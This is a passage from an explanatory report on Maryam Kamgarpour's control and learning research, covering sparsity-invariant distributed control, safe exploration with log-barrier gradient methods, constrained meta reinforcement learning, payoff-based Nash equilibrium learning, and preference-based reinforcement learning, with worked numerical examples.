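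K = [1 0; 0 0], from Y = [1 0; 0 0] and X = [1 0; 0 1],

K = [2 0; 0 1], from Y = [2 2; 0 1] and X = [1 1; 0 1].

Halfway between them, Y is [1.5 1; 0 0.5] and X is [1 0.5; 0 1], which gives the controller K = [1.5 0.25; 0 0.5]. The 0.25 in the top right means that controller 1 would have to use a measurement it doesn't receive.

Sparsity invariance avoids this by putting zeros in Y and X separately. For a 2-by-2 matrix,

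k₁₂ = (y₁₂x₁₁ − y₁₁x₁₂) / (x₁₁x₂₂ − x₁₂x₂₁),

so k₁₂ is certain to be zero if y₁₂ and x₁₂ both are. Mixtures preserve these two zeros, and the problem is convex again. The cost is that the search now excludes the second design, whose Y and X both have a non-zero entry in the top right. That design was perfectly permissible, and it might have been the best one. It cannot return in another form either, because K and G together determine Y and X.

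For larger systems, Furieri and colleagues represent the permitted entries by patterns of ones and zeros: S for K, T for Y and R for X. With p measurements, and ones on the diagonal of R, they proved that every allowed Y and X gives an allowed K exactly when

T ≤ S and TRᵖ⁻¹ ≤ S,

where ≤ means that the left-hand pattern has no one where S has a zero. Some earlier methods allowed X to have entries only on its diagonal. In the 2-by-2 case, the new condition also permits a non-zero x₂₁. That makes no difference with the G above, where x₂₁ is always zero, but it gives the computer more designs to choose from if either controller's input affects measurement 2. A short algorithm finds the least restrictive R for a given T under a slightly stricter version of the condition.

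The restriction excludes nothing, and the method finds the best controller, when the system has a property called quadratic invariance. This means that whenever controller i sees a measurement that controller j can influence, i also sees everything j sees. The small example lacks this property because controller 1 sees measurement 1, which controller 2 influences, but can't see measurement 2, which controller 2 can. The usual approach in such cases was to remove further measurements until the property held. Sparsity invariance does at least as well with a suitable choice of T.

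Furieri and colleagues compared the two approaches on an unstable system with five inputs and five measurements. The more impressive result came in discrete time, where the older approach found no workable controller. Theirs found one with a cost of 6.7278, and no permissible controller could achieve a cost below 6.7268. In continuous time, the new method reduced the cost from 7.3367 to 7.3098, with a lower bound of 7.2163. They describe this as a relative improvement of at least 22.3 per cent, which is the share of the gap to the lower bound that the new method closed. The cost itself fell by less than 0.4 per cent.

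For the discrete test they used another way of rewriting K, the input-output parametrisation, which the same four authors had introduced in 2019. With it, they did not need to find an initial stabilising controller, which can be difficult when each controller has little information. Sparsity invariance works with either form because it concerns only the positions of the zeros.

In the final report, Kamgarpour wrote that the project's new approach to distributed control would ensure optimal controllers even without convexity. For sparsity invariance, that guarantee requires quadratic invariance. Furieri and colleagues found the best controller in one example without quadratic invariance, but they could confirm it was the best only because they already knew the answer.

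## Safe learning and the EPFL laboratory's research programme

To design a distributed controller, Kamgarpour and her co-authors needed a model of how each input affects each measurement. A learner without such a model has to experiment, and a bad experiment can damage a real machine. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Usmanova, As and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tuning a factory machine while keeping its temperature below a limit, so that the machine doesn't break during the search for good settings.

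Safe exploration requires every policy the learner tries to satisfy the constraints. Many algorithms guarantee only that the constraints hold after convergence, or on average over training. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, point out that an average can hide individual violations. If one policy runs a machine two degrees over its temperature limit and the next runs it two degrees under, the average violation is zero even though the first policy overheated the machine.

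Even with safe exploration, a policy that satisfies the constraints of a constrained Markov decision process can still do harm in some runs, because those constraints apply to expected totals. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses a stricter definition from control theory, under which a system is safe only if it never enters an unsafe state.

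### From linear constraints to log barriers

Kamgarpour worked on this problem with Ilnura Usmanova and Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich. Their 2019 method handled only linear constraints. An algorithm can estimate all of a linear boundary from measurements on the safe side because the boundary is flat, but a curved boundary may bend where nobody has measured. In 2020 they addressed curved boundaries with a log barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the learner approaches the boundary.

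The number of measurements the 2020 method needed grew as d³/ε⁹, where d is the number of settings to tune and ε the acceptable error, so halving the error took 2⁹, or 512, times as many measurements. In 2022, Usmanova and colleagues reduced the requirement to d²/ε⁷, which lowers that factor to 128, and to d²/ε⁶ for convex problems, which lowers it to 64. Their method, LB-SGD (log-barrier stochastic gradient descent), can take larger steps because it assumes that the slopes of the functions change gradually. It still needs much more data than an existing method for convex problems whose constraints are known in advance, which needs only d²/ε³, so that halving the error takes eight times as many measurements.

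The main alternative was safe Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the measurements and tries only points that the model marks as safe with high confidence. It can find the best safe point overall, whereas LB-SGD may stop at a local optimum unless the problem is convex. But Bayesian methods scale poorly to many settings, because the number of measurements can grow exponentially with d, and doubling the measurements makes the calculations take about eight times as long. LB-SGD's updates need little computation, and it solved high-dimensional test problems on which LineBO, a Bayesian method adapted to high dimensions, struggled. In reinforcement learning tests, Usmanova and colleagues describe their method as effective at minimising constraint violations, which is a weaker claim than avoiding them.

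### One update, step by step

In reinforcement learning, LB-SGD maximises

B(θ) = V₀(θ) + η Σ log Vᵢ(θ).

Here θ is the list of numbers that defines the policy, V₀ is the expected total reward, and Vᵢ is the expected margin by which the policy satisfies constraint i. The logarithm of a small margin is a large negative number, so B falls steeply near the boundary. The constant η sets the strength of this effect.

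For each update, the learner runs the current policy many times and averages the rewards and margins it observes. From the same runs it estimates how each V would respond to a small change in θ, by checking which actions tended to come before higher totals. It combines these estimates into the gradient of the barrier function,

∇B = ∇V₀ + η Σ ∇Vᵢ/Vᵢ,

and moves θ a short way in that direction. Since the margin is in the denominator, a constraint pushes back harder as the policy gets closer to breaking it. The learner repeats the update until the gradient is nearly zero.

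Suppose the task is to maximise x subject to 1 − x ≥ 0, with η = 0.1. Then B(x) = x + 0.1 log(1 − x). Its slope is 1 − 0.1/(1 − x), which is zero at x = 0.9. This is 0.1 below the true optimum, x = 1. A smaller η would reduce this gap but bring the learner closer to the boundary.

At x = 0 the slope is 0.9. A step size of 1 takes the learner to 0.9, but a step size of 1.2 takes it to 1.08 and breaks the constraint. The barrier alone doesn't keep the learner safe, because a long step can jump over it. A fixed step size doesn't solve the problem. At x = 0.5 the slope is 0.8, so the step size of 1 that was safe at x = 0 would take the learner to 1.3.

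Ni and Kamgarpour set the step size from a cautious estimate of the remaining margin. In this example, with exact measurements, their formula takes x from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then about 0.80. Each step covers at most half the remaining distance to the boundary. Real measurements are noisy, and the learner needs more of them near the boundary. Halving the smallest margin can require 16 times as many runs to estimate the gradient equally well.

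### What the guarantee requires

Kamgarpour and Ni, a researcher at SYCAMORE, first released their paper in 2023. The 2022 analysis, applied directly to reinforcement learning, would have guaranteed only a point where the gradient vanishes, which could be a poor policy. They proved that, under further assumptions, a small barrier gradient implies a nearly optimal policy. With high probability, every policy used during learning also satisfies the constraints. The number of samples grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error, so halving the error takes about 64 times as many samples. A comparable method that satisfies the constraints only on average needs about 1/ε⁴, or 16 times as many samples for the same improvement.

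Because even the first policy must satisfy the constraints, the learner must start from one already known to be safe, with some margin. Near the boundary, some change to the policy must also increase every nearly exhausted margin at once. This condition can fail in a narrow corridor between two hazards, where moving away from one means approaching the other. The policy must keep some randomness so that it continues to explore, and the family of policies must contain a good approximation to the best one. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* (2025), a later outside account of LB-SGD, likewise describes the method's safety as depending on a safe start and the prescribed step sizes and sampling, as well as the barrier.

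The sample bound also contains a very large constant that depends on the discount factor γ, which weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With a single constraint, the bound includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)²², which is 10²² for γ = 0.9, more samples than anyone could collect. The theorem shows how the number of samples needed grows as the error shrinks, but an engineer could not use it to plan an experiment.

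Ni and Kamgarpour tested LB-SGD in a gridworld, a simulated grid of cells that the learner crosses one move at a time. LB-SGD explored safely using step sizes it set from the data. Two competing methods also explored safely, but only after the researchers tuned their step sizes by hand. LB-SGD found the optimal policy with fewer samples than one of them, RPG-PD.

### Practising in a simulator first

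In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) use a simulator, where safety violations do no harm, to reduce the amount of learning needed in the real world. The simulator produces many variants of a task, such as a robot hand with different amounts of friction. The algorithm picks a representative set of variants and computes a nearly optimal policy for each, and one cautious policy that is safe on all of them.

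On the real task, the learner is not told which variant it faces. It starts with the cautious policy and gradually mixes in the candidate with the highest predicted reward. If the observed rewards or costs differ too much from the prediction, it discards that candidate and tries the next.

"Mixing" here means choosing one of the two policies at random at the start of each run. Suppose the cautious policy has a margin of 1 and the candidate a margin of −4. The learner could use the candidate in one run out of five, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. The mixture would satisfy the constraint, although those runs would follow a policy that breaks it. That may be acceptable if the constraint limits wear on a machine, but much less so if it concerns collisions. In practice the algorithm starts with a lower share, because it uses a worst-case margin for each new candidate.

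The number of real-world samples grows as C/ε², where C is the number of variants needed to represent the range of possible tasks and also grows as ε shrinks. If the variants differ in one quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, C grows as 1/ε, so halving the error ε takes about eight times as many samples, compared with 64 times as many for LB-SGD. If they differ in many quantities spread evenly over wide ranges, C can become so large that the practice hardly helps.

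Ni and Kamgarpour also proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer samples. Their earlier paper had left open whether LB-SGD needs many samples because of its method or because safe exploration requires them. The new lower bound applies even to algorithms that may break the constraints while learning, as long as the final policy is safe, so safe exploration adds little to the worst-case number of samples in this setting.

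The experiment used a 7-by-7 gridworld in which the learner had to reach a goal while limiting its time in hazardous cells. The tasks differed only in how often a move went in a random direction. Over ten test tasks, all four methods satisfied the constraint. The new method lost roughly 50 per cent less reward during learning than the best of the other three, which included LB-SGD. The test was easy because a single number described each task and the researchers could compute the optimal policies exactly.

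The constraint in the test was also fairly loose. Each step in a hazardous cell counted as 10, and the expected discounted total could not exceed 1.5. A policy would have passed even if, in a quarter of its runs, it spent one step in such a cell five steps after the start.

Other researchers have made progress in 2026 with methods that learn a model of the system. In a two-dimensional test in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), the region that the algorithm could certify as safe grew by about 27.7 per cent as its model became more accurate. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) reports no constraint violations on classic control tasks. Its algorithm alternates between enlarging the safe region and improving the model until it cannot improve either one further. Kushwaha and Biron write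 that the main obstacle to wider use of the safe-learning methods they review is systems with many variables, or with variables that the learner cannot observe, and an experiment on a 49-cell grid does not test a method on either kind of system.

### Learning equilibria from payoffs

With Tatiana Tatarenko, Kamgarpour has studied players that affect one another and observe only the costs of their own actions, which is called bandit feedback. A player can still learn by varying its action slightly at random around a current average, then shifting that average toward actions that tend to have lower costs.

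*Payoff-Based Approach to Learning Nash Equilibria in Convex Games* (2016) proved that a payoff-based procedure converges to a Nash equilibrium under a condition on how the players' costs interact. The paper includes simulations with 10 and 100 electricity users who do not know how the market sets the price.

Players can fail to converge even in a very simple game. Suppose one player chooses x and has cost xy, while the other chooses y and has cost −xy. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). If they start at (1, 0) and each takes a step of size 0.1 in the direction that lowers its own cost, they arrive at (1, 0.1), slightly further from the equilibrium. If they continue, they spiral outwards.

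*Learning Nash Equilibria in Monotone Games* (2019) deals with this difficulty by adding a small extra cost that draws each player's action towards a fixed point, such as zero, and fades over time. The result covers monotone games. If M(a) lists the slope of each player's cost with respect to its own action, a game is monotone when

(M(a) − M(a′)) · (a − a′) ≥ 0

for any two sets of actions a and a′. In the xy game the left-hand side is always zero, so the game only just qualifies. In a strongly monotone game, the left-hand side must be at least a fixed multiple of the squared distance between a and a′. This rules out the xy game and makes it easier to show how fast the players converge.

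Players may also share a constraint, such as the capacity of a power line, so that each player's options depend on what the others do. An equilibrium under such constraints is called a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (2024), by Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, gives a convergence rate for learning from payoffs in strongly monotone games with linear shared constraints, which they describe as the first such rate. Their earlier *Learning Generalized Nash Equilibria in a Class of Convex Games* (2017) gave a long-run bound under strong monotonicity but left open how tight it was.

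### Learning what people want

All these methods require someone to write down the reward or cost. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) instead learn the reward by asking a person which of two runs is better, an approach that developers also use to fine-tune language models. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a pole's angle and speed, and the algorithm learns the weights. In their model, people usually prefer the run with the higher total reward but sometimes make mistakes. A person picks the better run about 73 per cent of the time when the totals differ by 1, and about 95 per cent when they differ by 3.

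In each round, the algorithm estimates the weights from the answers so far and adds random noise, with more noise where the estimate is less certain. It then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good policy for these altered weights, and submits a run of this policy and a run of the previous one for comparison. The noise leads the algorithm to try policies whose value is still unclear. Calculating the most informative policy directly would be intractable.

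A second version collects pairs of runs in batches and selects only the most informative pairs for people to judge. Several people can then answer at the same time, without waiting for the algorithm between questions.

The researchers tested both versions on a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. With at most 150 comparisons, both versions performed about as well as standard reinforcement learning, which used 4,915,200 reward measurements. The second version needed the fewest comparisons. These figures don't include the amount of policy training, which was 900 steps for the preference method and, judging by its number of measurements, only 50 for the standard method. A computer also generated the answers, using the task's built-in reward formula. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues acknowledge that harder tasks and real human answers would be a stronger test.

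EPFL also lists inverse learning among Kamgarpour's research interests. This is the study of how to infer the reward or constraints behind someone's choices by observing their behaviour. Several explanations may fit equally well. For example, a driver who never takes a certain road may dislike it or may not be allowed to use it. The difference matters when conditions change, because a large enough time saving could overcome the dislike but not the ban.

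### The laboratory and CONCISE

SYCAMORE's researchers work on learning and power grids. EPFL lists Giulio Salizzoni as a group member interested in multiagent learning and optimisation. Daniele De Cecco joined as a doctoral student in November 2025 to work on distributed control, especially for smart grids, according to EPFL's *New PhD Student*. EPFL has also listed Tony Wood as a scientist in the group. He earned his doctorate in 2018 at the Automatic Control Laboratory in Zurich, where Kamgarpour had worked.

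CONCISE, the project funded by her Consolidator Grant from 2026, aims to combine the work on safety with the work on games. Its subject is stochastic dynamic games, in which several agents act repeatedly and the situation changes through both their choices and chance. CORDIS gives the examples of self-driving cars that must avoid collisions when other road users are unpredictable, and power grids with a variable renewable supply.

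A method that keeps one learner safe may not work for several. Suppose two agents choose x and y and must keep x + y ≤ 1. If both start at 0, either can safely move to 0.6 while the other stays at 0. If both move, the total is 1.2 and they break the constraint, even though each step would have been safe alone.

Kamgarpour plans to combine stochastic control methods for handling safety and partial information with game theory results on which games are tractable and how efficient their equilibria are. She would also use flexible models from learning theory, such as neural networks, that come with guarantees. EPFL's *Three STI Professors win ERC Consolidator Grants* (2025) lists algorithms with provable safety and predictability among the expected outcomes.

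Her existing results cover parts of this problem. The method in the 2026 simulator paper guarantees safety during learning, but only for a single agent. The 2024 paper with Tatarenko allows many players and shared constraints, but its theorem concerns how fast the players approach an equilibrium. For CONCISE, she plans to test the algorithms on problems in transport, power systems and robotics, using her laboratory's robotics testbed and its collaborations with the energy sector.
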